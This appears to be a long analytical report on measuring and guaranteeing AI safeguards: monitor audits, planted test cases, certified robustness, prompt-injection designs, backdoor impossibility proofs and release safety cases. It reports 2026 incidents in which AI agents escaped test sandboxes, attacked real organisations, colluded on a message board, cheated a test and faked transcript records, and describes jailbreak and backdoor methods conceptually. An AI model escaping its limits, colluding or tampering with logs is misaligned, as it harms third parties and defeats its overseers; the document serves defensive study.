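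Developers can find more missed cases in the same reading time by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the monitor's threshold. Suppose six of the ten missed cases are among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations. Reading a random half of these would find three on average, and doubling the number found gives an estimate of the group's total. This audit can't find the other four cases, which received low scores, perhaps because they are a kind the monitor doesn't recognise. Developers should therefore still draw part of the sample at random from all unflagged conversations, even though that part will usually contain no missed cases.

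Reviewers can also miss failures. Someone checking a conversation for fake bank messages may overlook malicious code, so the bound on missed cases should be divided by the audit's sensitivity, the fraction of failures in the reviewed conversations that reviewers catch.

### What two monitors can reveal about a third group

A developer with two monitors can estimate how many cases both of them missed. Biologists use the same idea to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

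Suppose one monitor finds 40 confirmed cases, another finds 30, and 12 cases are on both lists. The second monitor found 12 of the first one's 40 cases, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all cases, its own 30 cases imply a total of about 100:

total ≈ (40 × 30)/12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different cases (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain unseen. The estimate is rough because only 12 cases appear on both lists. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total to 97, with an approximate 95% interval from 65 to 129.

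The calculation assumes that the monitors' mistakes are unrelated, meaning that the second monitor is no more likely than usual to miss a case the first one missed. This is often false. If there were another 100 cases in Polish and neither monitor could read Polish, neither list would change, and the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 200. Two classifiers trained on similar examples probably miss many of the same cases, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

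The estimate can also be too high. If one monitor specialised in the text of single messages and the other in patterns across accounts, they would overlap less than two unrelated monitors, and the formula would overestimate the number of unseen cases. The developer can check the estimate against a third source, such as reports from banks. If the two monitors had found 58% of all cases, they should also have found about 58% of those the banks report. A much lower share would suggest that the monitors share a blind spot, though the banks will also miss some kinds of cases.

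### Planting known cases in live traffic

A developer can measure sensitivity more easily when it knows in advance which conversations are harmful. It can write harmful conversations itself, or alter old ones it has confirmed were harmful, and send them through ordinary accounts among the real traffic. The reviewers shouldn't know which accounts these are. The developer then checks whether the monitor flags each planted conversation, whether a reviewer opens it, and whether anybody acts on it.

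Say the company plants 200 fake-message requests. The monitor flags 180, reviewers open 150 of those within a week, and they recognise 120 as fraud. The monitor's sensitivity is 90%, but the sensitivity of the whole process is 60%. If the company found no real fraud in a million conversations during the same period, its bound would be five cases per million based on the whole process, instead of 3.3 based on the monitor alone. Reviewers never open 30 of the flagged cases and fail to recognise another 30 that they do open, so extra staff would address only half of the losses in review.

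Someone has to write the planted cases, so they can't measure sensitivity to failures nobody has thought of. They also stay the same while attackers adapt. If 80% of real failures resemble the planted ones and the process catches 60% of those, but only 5% of the rest, its true sensitivity is 49%. The developer would know the 60% but would have to guess the 80% and the 5%. Model misbehaviour is even harder to plant, since a scripted imitation may lack whatever makes the real thing hard to spot. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could evade its reasoning monitors in adversarial tests. A monitor may therefore catch nearly all the planted cases and still do badly against a model that hides its intentions.

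OpenAI announced something close to planted cases in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion. It is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. The probes can measure sensitivity, but an untouched decoy can't, because the intruder may have gone elsewhere.

### How long the 2026 intrusions went unnoticed

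Several intrusions by AI agents in 2026 show how these losses add up. The dates below come from the companies' reports and, for the Australian case, from government documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Intrusion | Date of event | Developer recognised it | Disclosure | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | Victims from 27 July, public 30 July | Anthropic, in a review of old runs |
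| OpenAI's agent, Medicare statistics portal | 19 June (Australian time) | By 12 August | Agency 10 September, public later | OpenAI, in a review of old runs |
| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face 16 July, OpenAI 21 July | Hugging Face |

Google's Gemini also gained access to three real companies' systems in May during a cybersecurity test, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a short Ukrainian news report. The report calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April. The article gives too little detail to calculate a detection delay.

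### Anthropic: six runs in 141,006

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in six of the runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

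In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real, but convinced itself otherwise and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped after concluding that the target was real.

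The earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months or more. Anthropic had the transcripts all along, and it found all three incidents within a day of starting to look. It acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

An occasional random audit might not have helped much. A random sample of 10,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had a 64% chance of containing none of the six. Anthropic found them because it knew what to search for, but such a focused search could have missed others, so six is a minimum.

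### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. When the Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block and read non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the intrusion in the review it began after the Hugging Face incident.

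The intrusion took place on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later. Another 29 days passed before the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It sent the message to an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency's staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours.

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Some delay is understandable, because the review covered billions of runs and a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce 100,000 false alarms per billion. But false alarms better explain the time it takes to find a real case than four weeks of silence after documenting one. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary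 inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents and was still using about 7,000 specialised chips to search some 50 petabytes of data. In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) had described only "a small number of cases" in which its models used exposed login details on other services. Both statements may have been accurate when OpenAI made them, since the July update covered only what the search had found by that date.

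### Hugging Face: the alarms that did go off

In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with its usual cyber classifiers switched off. The agents were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they found a way out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to help them cheat on the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

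OpenAI's report lists several earlier signs:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI took it offline and repaired it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
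- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again, three days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it linked its agents to the intrusion.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In terms of the planted-case example, the monitor flagged the case and a reviewer opened it, but the last step failed. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognize the significance of the agents' communication at the time. A test of the alert tool's sensitivity would still have counted 27 June as a success, because the monitor flagged the case.

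Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its own systems within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a program that uses a language model to sort security signals, and says that the combination of several signals revealed the attack. While trying to contain the attack, the company tried to analyse it with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. These blocks were false positives, and the company used an open-weight model instead.

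OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection with the incident in mind, so the claim resembles a test on a planted case whose answer the developer already knows. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI now expects the teams it pages to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Whether staff can follow this rule depends on the false positive rate, because a thousand false alarms for every real one would either constantly halt the research or lead people to dismiss alerts quickly.

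### Checking whether the records were complete

METR's investigators had to consider how much of the attack their data left out. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for known signs of the intrusion. A search like this is likely to miss agents that did something unexpected. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, which it selected with a simpler search for any use of the main message board.

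To check this larger set, METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its data produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, the data contained only a little over 90% of that activity. Even if METR had traced all 100 messages, the rule of three would have supported a claim of only about 97%. The sample also excluded messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, which METR believes were a small minority.

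METR also found tampering in about 7% of the transcripts, where an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. The cases it found were all small and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler changes. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors read. METR relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and one overlooked a large amount of data for some time before anyone noticed.

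### Test runs and customers' conversations

All of these intrusions happened in runs by developers or their testing partners, without the full safeguards of a released product. They don't show how often customers' agents break into other systems, or how long a developer would take to notice. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, its product's software and standing instructions cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. Both companies were assessing their own safeguards after the fact, but it would be surprising if the safeguards made no difference.

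In another respect, the developers' own runs should have been easier to monitor than customers' use. The companies controlled the accounts and could read the transcripts, with no reseller or zero-retention agreement limiting their access. They still took weeks or months to recognise what had happened, mainly because nobody had looked at the right records or understood an alert. Live classifiers may check customers' conversations more closely, but when they miss something, the developer often has fewer records to review.

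The delays in the table are probably also shorter than the true average, because they include only intrusions that somebody found. An intrusion from April that nobody has noticed yet has no detection date, so it isn't in the table. Developers also can't count on victims to notice the intrusions that monitoring misses. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not, and Services Australia learned of its intrusion from OpenAI's email.

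## Can any method guarantee that a safeguard will hold?

Tests can miss an attack and monitoring can miss the harm that follows, so a developer might prefer a proof that the attack can't succeed. A guarantee here is a statement that holds for every input in a stated set, given stated assumptions. If the company with the writing assistant never connects it to an email system, the company can guarantee that no prompt will make the assistant email a customer's draft to a stranger. The set is all possible prompts, and the assumption is that the assistant has no other way to send email.

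A test that finds no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, but a guarantee rules out every failure within the set of inputs it covers. An attacker can therefore succeed only by using an input outside that set or exploiting a false assumption behind the guarantee.

Some existing guarantees cover small changes to an input. Others limit what an input can cause, as in the email example.

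### Certificates against small changes

An attacker can often alter a photo so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier gives it a different label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a simple procedure prevents this for changes up to a certain size:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each.
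2. Classify all the copies and return the most common label.
3. From the counts, calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of the chance that a noisy copy gets that label.
4. If p is above one half, calculate the certified radius, R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. No change smaller than R can alter the returned label. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is 0.64. A change of size 1, for comparison, could turn one pixel from black to white or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 brightness levels each.

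The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the labels of only a limited share of them. It doesn't depend on the classifier's internal structure. Estimating p from a sample leaves a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. But the developer generates the noise, so the sample is certain to come from the right population, which is rarely true of a sample of attackers' prompts.

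The procedure takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each photo from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and each certificate took 110 seconds. Noise also makes the classifier less accurate. The version tuned for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of photos correctly, and 49% were both correctly labelled and certified to at least that radius. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%.

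Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, give a certificate for language models against attackers who add text to a harmful request, such as a string of nonsense at the end. Their procedure, erase-and-check, deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, such as 20. A filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the procedure rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added at most 20 tokens to the end, one of these versions is the original request, so the procedure rejects the prompt as long as the filter flags that request.

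This protection therefore covers the same share of harmful requests as the filter detects when they are undisguised. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, that share was 92% on AdvBench, and the procedure let 97% of harmless prompts through. With a smaller filter, the figures were 100% and 98%, although its training data included AdvBench requests.

The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may add text. For a prompt of 100 tokens, of which up to 20 could be the attacker's additions:

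| Added text | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| One block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | more than 10^20 |

Even the last row covers only additions to a request. Rephrasing the request or translating it into Polish falls outside S, and so does any attack whose original request the filter doesn't recognise as harmful.

Later certificates have the same limitation. SmoothLLM, an earlier method, randomly alters characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) shows that attack success rates fall gradually as more characters change, and assumes instead that attacks fail with at least a stated probability. This is more realistic, but the probability is measured on past attacks, so the certificate depends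 partly on future attacks behaving like them.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that is certified against a limited number of changes to the prompt. On Llama-3, it cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters. The 1.2% is a test result, and only the certificate extends to untried attacks. A complete rewording would presumably change more of the prompt than the certificate allows.

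### Designs that limit what untrusted text can cause

A different kind of guarantee is possible against prompt injection, because the developer can often tell where text came from even if no filter can detect whether it is malicious. In CaMeL, a 2025 design that uses this information, one model writes a plan from the user's request before the system reads any untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text and can only answer structured questions about it.

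Suppose a user asks an AI to summarise today's emails and send the summary to her manager. The plan is to read the emails, summarise them and send the summary. An email that tells the AI to forward the whole inbox to a stranger may fool the quarantined model, but it can't add a step to the plan. This guarantee holds however the email is worded, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

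*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system from Microsoft called FIDES. It labels every piece of data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and anything computed from the data inherits the labels. Before each important action, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. For example, once an untrusted email has entered the planner's context, the policy can forbid the planner from emailing outsiders. FIDES stores untrusted text in variables that the planner can pass along without reading, so the planner loses fewer abilities to these restrictions.

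With suitable policies, the FIDES planner stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every planner they tested, including FIDES, so the protection came from the checks. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1. With the checks off, FIDES's added mechanisms reduced its usefulness by 6.3%.

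An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen can lose much more performance, because it normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026), a model writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. This approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still can't add a step to the plan, but can show the agent a misleading screen that sends it down a harmful branch already there, such as one that opens a malicious website.

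Restricting the quarantined model to short answers doesn't solve this, because a single yes or no can be enough to choose the branch, as Khodayari and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026). Asking the user to approve each doubtful step helps only while the user reads the requests, and people who see many requests start approving them automatically. *Secure-CUA* (2026) proposes letting screen content influence an agent's commands only in ways that a specification for the task permits, but the protection is only as good as the specification.

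In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves more exactly when a design prevents leaks. The proofs compare an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an injection reveals nothing beyond what an attacker could learn from the imaginary one. One theorem covers systems that permanently withdraw every tool an injection could use by the time they first read untrusted text. Such a system is secure for any plan, provided that each injection triggers a single tool call and that neither secrets nor the monitor's replies affect when the model obeys.

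Small changes to the design can remove the guarantee. If the system withdraws the email tool only after the model has read both the untrusted email and a secret, the model can send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. If a user approves the use of the email tool rather than an exact message, the model can follow an injected instruction and use that approval to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted to send. The secure version is also restrictive, because an agent that has lost its email tool can't answer the email it has just read.

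### What the impossibility proofs assume

Other researchers have proved that certain kinds of perfect protection can't exist. These proofs have assumptions too, and a practical system may be able to avoid some of them.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train its loan classifier. A dishonest trainer can build in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key turn a rejection into an approval by changing a few digits of the loan amount. In one construction, which works for any classifier, someone who queries the model without the key can't feasibly find even one input that exposes the backdoor. In another, inspecting the weights and the training data doesn't help either. A classifier that fails after a tiny change to any input can therefore be indistinguishable from a robust one.

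The proofs assume that the trainer is dishonest and that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are hard to solve. The backdoor that survives full inspection works only for particular, fairly simple training methods. A developer that trains its own model doesn't have to worry about a dishonest trainer, but its customers do. A customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the trainer followed the agreed method. The customer could also use randomized smoothing, whose theorem holds for any classifier, including one with a backdoor. That works if the backdoor needs only changes to the input that are smaller than the certified radius, but a trainer who knows the noise level can design one that needs larger changes.

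*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only add mislabelled training examples is in a weaker position. If a model can learn the backdoor's trigger rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part. The result also doesn't affect Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors, because the trainer in their work can plant backdoors in other ways.

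*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter much faster than the model it protects can't catch every harmful prompt. An attacker can hide a harmful request in an ordinary-looking prompt, behind a mathematical puzzle that is quick to create but slow to solve. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

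This proof needs four things to be true:

- **Puzzles of this kind exist.** Cryptographers widely believe this, and a practical system can't do much about it.
- **The filter is much faster than the model.** A developer could run a slower filter on suspicious requests, but matching the model's computing time on everything would be expensive.
- **The filter can't see inside the model.** Anthropic's probe reads the model's activations, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. That doesn't prove that the probe works.
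- **The model solves the puzzle and obeys.** Ball and colleagues constructed a model that does this and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They prove that some models can't be protected by such filters, and a developer's own model may not be one of them.

They reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw once considered theoretical to steal over $60 million through the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. That precedent is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is against current models.

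A filter on the answers avoids the problem if harmful answers are easy to recognise. When they aren't, even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail, as Ball and colleagues proved in a separate theorem about output filters.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Defense Trilemma* that software that rewrites prompts before the model sees them can't remove every unsafe prompt if it also leaves safe prompts alone and always treats nearly identical prompts in nearly identical ways. The proof doesn't cover a filter that passes one prompt and blocks a nearly identical one, because that filter doesn't meet the last condition.

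The argument most relevant to everyday misuse does not depend on cryptography. A security tester and an attacker can send the same request, claim the same job and give the same answers to follow-up questions. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (July 2026) points out that a safeguard must then treat them alike. The paper also calculates the minimum help an attacker will get for a given amount of help to legitimate users.

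Suppose a model can refuse a request, explain the cause of a vulnerability, or write a complete exploit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the explanation is worth 0.6 to a legitimate tester and 0.2 to an attacker, while the exploit is worth 1 to the tester and 0.9 to the attacker. If the developer wants testers to get 0.8 on average, the safest way is to give the explanation half the time and the exploit half the time. The attacker then gets 0.55 on average. Asking more questions or using a better classifier can't lower this figure if the attacker can copy everything the tester says and does.

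The argument assumes that every useful answer has some harmful use, and that attackers can copy all the evidence a safeguard uses. A developer can weaken the first assumption by finding answers that help testers much more than burglars, which lowers the burglar's share without removing it. It can avoid the second by requiring a credential that is hard to copy, such as proof of employment at a security firm. The burglar's 0.55 can fall to 0.1 only if the credential distinguishes legitimate from malicious use with at least 72.5% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. It can fall to zero while testers still get help only if some testers hold credentials that no attacker ever gets. Thieves who steal access keys, like those Anthropic found, make that hard. Requiring a credential also means giving up open access, since people without one would get less help.

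Imperfect safeguards can still be useful. If a developer instead gave everyone the full exploit 80% of the time and refused otherwise, testers would still get 0.8, but burglars would get 0.72 instead of 0.55. Accepting 0.6 for testers would reduce what burglars get to 0.2. The calculation assumes an attacker who imitates a professional perfectly, and many real attackers can't or don't bother to. The cryptographic results show that a successful attack exists in certain systems, but a safeguard can be worth having if most attackers would give up before finding that attack.

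### What a proof leaves to testing

A developer with a proof still has to check that its assumptions are true of the deployed system. SmoothLLM's certificate was mathematically sound, but measurements of real attacks showed that its assumption rarely held. FIDES assumes that nobody has tampered with the descriptions of the agent's tools. The guarantee about the writing assistant assumes that it can't reach an email server, but OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered in 2026 that agents they believed had no internet access could get online. Testers can try to break such assumptions directly, which is a narrower task than looking for every possible jailbreak.

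The proven property may also leave out part of the harm. Dongol gives the example of an agent that may send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection makes it send the calendar to someone who hasn't requested a meeting. The agent still counts as secure because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting one, but the user might reasonably object. The proofs also don't cover an injection that deletes files without revealing anything. A monitor that blocks every action would satisfy the proven property, so the developer has to measure separately whether the agent can still do its job.

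Finally, the proof may describe an idealized version of the system the developer built. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that software for tracking where data came from is easy to get wrong at boundaries such as where data enters from an outside tool. Its solution is to prove the security properties of the program that runs the agent, so that no separate implementation can differ from the proved one. People still have to label the incoming data correctly, because a stranger's email marked as trusted would pass every check. Where the proof covers only a model of the system, testers can at least try known failures on the real code. Dongol's method helps because each proof that a design leaks also produces a specific case to test.

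## How are tests and monitoring combined in a decision to release?

Knowing that an expert needed seven hours to find a jailbreak isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. That delay could stop attackers who give up after an afternoon, but not those willing to spend months. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that developers need thresholds for such measurements, tied to a level of risk, before they can base transparent decisions on them. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which AISI staff helped to write, shows one way to translate the hours into a level of risk.

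Some models don't need this kind of argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes two kinds of safety case. An inability safety case argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing at all, while a control safety case relies on safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that their hypothetical assistant would give a novice real help without safeguards, so they need a control case.

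### From hours to expected harm

The developer starts with a red team. Experts on the threat write harmful requests for each stage of the attack and hide them from the people who build the safeguards. The red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, in any order, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's). When the developer would have banned a red-teamer's account, it tells the red-teamer and adds a time penalty instead, because a real ban would interrupt the search. It estimates the penalty by having a separate team try to get around the identity checks.

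This gives the developer an estimate of how much time the safeguards cost an attacker. An "uplift model" then turns the time into expected damage per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how long attackers are prepared to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. The developer calculates R for a world without its assistant and for a world with the protected assistant, and releases the assistant only if the difference, called the uplift, is below a threshold.

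Experts estimate a, D, f(t) and the chance of success without the assistant. Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities help them estimate the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and Q, the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day. The red team supplies E(r), the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. The chance of success with the protected assistant follows from these:

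p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In this model, safeguards only slow attackers down, so those with limited patience don't get as far. The answers they do get are just as useful.

Suppose 100 novices a year try to write ransomware. Eighty give up after two months and twenty after six, and each successful attack does $10 million of damage. If the safeguards triple the time an attacker needs, six months of work achieves what two months would with an unprotected assistant.

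| | Success after two months | Success after six months | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | $2 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 2% | 10% | $36 million |
| Protected assistant | 0% | 2% | $4 million |

The assistant adds $2 million a year to the expected damage with its safeguards and would add $34 million without them. If the threshold is $5 million a year, the developer can release the assistant only with the safeguards.

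### When the estimate stops holding

After release, somebody may find a faster way past the safeguards. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues therefore keeps its red team working and lets it search social media for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a real attacker could. If the estimated risk is about to pass the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

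To check whether reacting within a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated novices who begin their attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In the run they report, the risk passed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared, so a developer that reacts within one month has two months to spare. The risk rises slowly because a novice's attempt can take months, and the jailbreak speeds up only the remaining work.

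A month would be far too long if a jailbroken model could do most of the work in days. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem, and it may be a large one. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took three days. No novice directed them, but their speed suggests that the paper's margin doesn't apply to cyberattacks by capable agents.

The three months also depend on how quickly the developer learns of the jailbreak. If it takes two months to notice and one to respond, no margin is left. OpenAI and Anthropic took weeks or months to recognise some intrusions by their own agents. Reports from outsiders can also get lost. Rich Barton-Cooper, who wrote the AI Frontiers article on jailbreak disclosure with Adam Gleave, sent a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He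 received only an automated reply.

A developer can act quickly once it is paying attention. Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 within 18 days of the government's order, although the classifier had to block only one known technique.

Attackers may also hold back a good jailbreak until it is worth more. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models this choice by assuming that a jailbreak worth 1 unit today will be worth 2 after the models' capability has doubled once, and 3 after it has doubled twice. If there is a 30% chance that the developer fixes the vulnerability during each doubling, waiting for one doubling is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 units on average, which is better than using the jailbreak now. At a 60% chance, waiting is worth only 0.8 units, so using it now is better. The steady growth in value is a guess, but the example shows why a quiet period after release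 is weak evidence that nobody has a working jailbreak, and why it is useful to look for jailbreaks that nobody has used yet.

### Do hired testers resemble real attackers?

In the safety case, red-teamers must be more competent on average than the novices they represent. To address the most obvious ways a red team could fail to try, the developer pays large bonuses for success, drops red-teamers who do much worse than the others, and hires nobody who owns shares in the company.

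A red team can match outside attackers in skill more easily than in number. Suppose five red-teamers each have a 2% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a month. There is a 90% chance that none of them does. If 1,000 people outside the company each have a 0.5% chance, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one succeeds, and the others can use the method if that person posts it. The average red-teamer in this example is four times as likely to find a jailbreak as the average outsider, yet the test would probably miss one that outsiders find. This is one reason Clymer and colleagues keep testing after release and include a public bounty.

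Jailbreaking skill may also be the wrong basis for matching a red team to real attackers. Anthropic studied the 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk users from low-risk ones, but that "orchestration" now does. A red team of jailbreak specialists could be better than most attackers at getting a single answer and worse at combining many answers into an operation.

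### How much depends on the estimates?

In the ransomware example, 20 of the 100 novices keep going for six months. If 60 did, the uplift would be $6 million instead of $2 million, and the developer shouldn't release the assistant. Nobody has measured how long would-be ransomware writers persist, so honest experts could easily give either number.

The estimate also depends on the structure of the model. Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. But an assistant that makes crime look easier might lead more people to attempt it. If its release doubled the number of attempts to 200, the expected damage would be $8 million, and the uplift would again be $6 million. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Mavroudis and Papadatos, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks in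 which AI can change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they do. These models are more realistic, but experts have to guess more numbers to use them.

Clymer and colleagues call their version a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is generally more useful than no model. I think that's right, mainly because a critic can point to the number they dispute. But a developer should report the range of results that its experts' estimates allow. Choosing the most cautious value for every input isn't a complete solution, because the model would then trigger an alarm for nearly every release.

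### Why layers can't simply be multiplied

Developers often defend a release by pointing to several layers of safeguards. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and claim that only 1% get past both, but the correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

The last term equals B's ordinary miss rate only if the two classifiers' mistakes are independent. If B misses exactly the attacks that A misses, the last term is 100%, and 10% of attacks get past both. The combined rate could be below 1% if B is better than usual at catching the attacks that A misses.

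Classifiers often make the same mistakes because they were trained in the same way. Suppose the company with the writing assistant trained both classifiers on single messages, and neither recognises an attack that is spread over a long conversation. Such attacks make up 5% of the test set. Each classifier misses about 5.3% of the other attacks, independently of the other classifier. Each still misses 10% of attacks overall, but both miss the same 5.3% of all attacks, about five times the 1% calculated by multiplying their miss rates.

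A model could realistically have a weakness in long conversations. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic warned, in a paper dated 13 November 2026, that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

The company can measure the combined miss rate directly by running the second classifier on the attacks that got past the first. If 200 of 2,000 attacks get past the first classifier and 80 of those also get past the second, the combined miss rate is 4% for that set of attacks. Clymer and colleagues avoid most of the problem by having the red team attack all the safeguards except account bans at once.

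### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A developer that keeps looking for jailbreaks after release will find some, and it has to decide which ones justify restricting the model. The scoring scheme that Anthropic proposed for this on 30 June 2026 was an outline, which it had begun to draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A fuller draft from Anthropic spells out the four ratings:

| Rating | Low | High |
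|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output speeds up even experts at a dangerous task |
| Breadth | The method works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the method takes months of specialist work | The method is already public |

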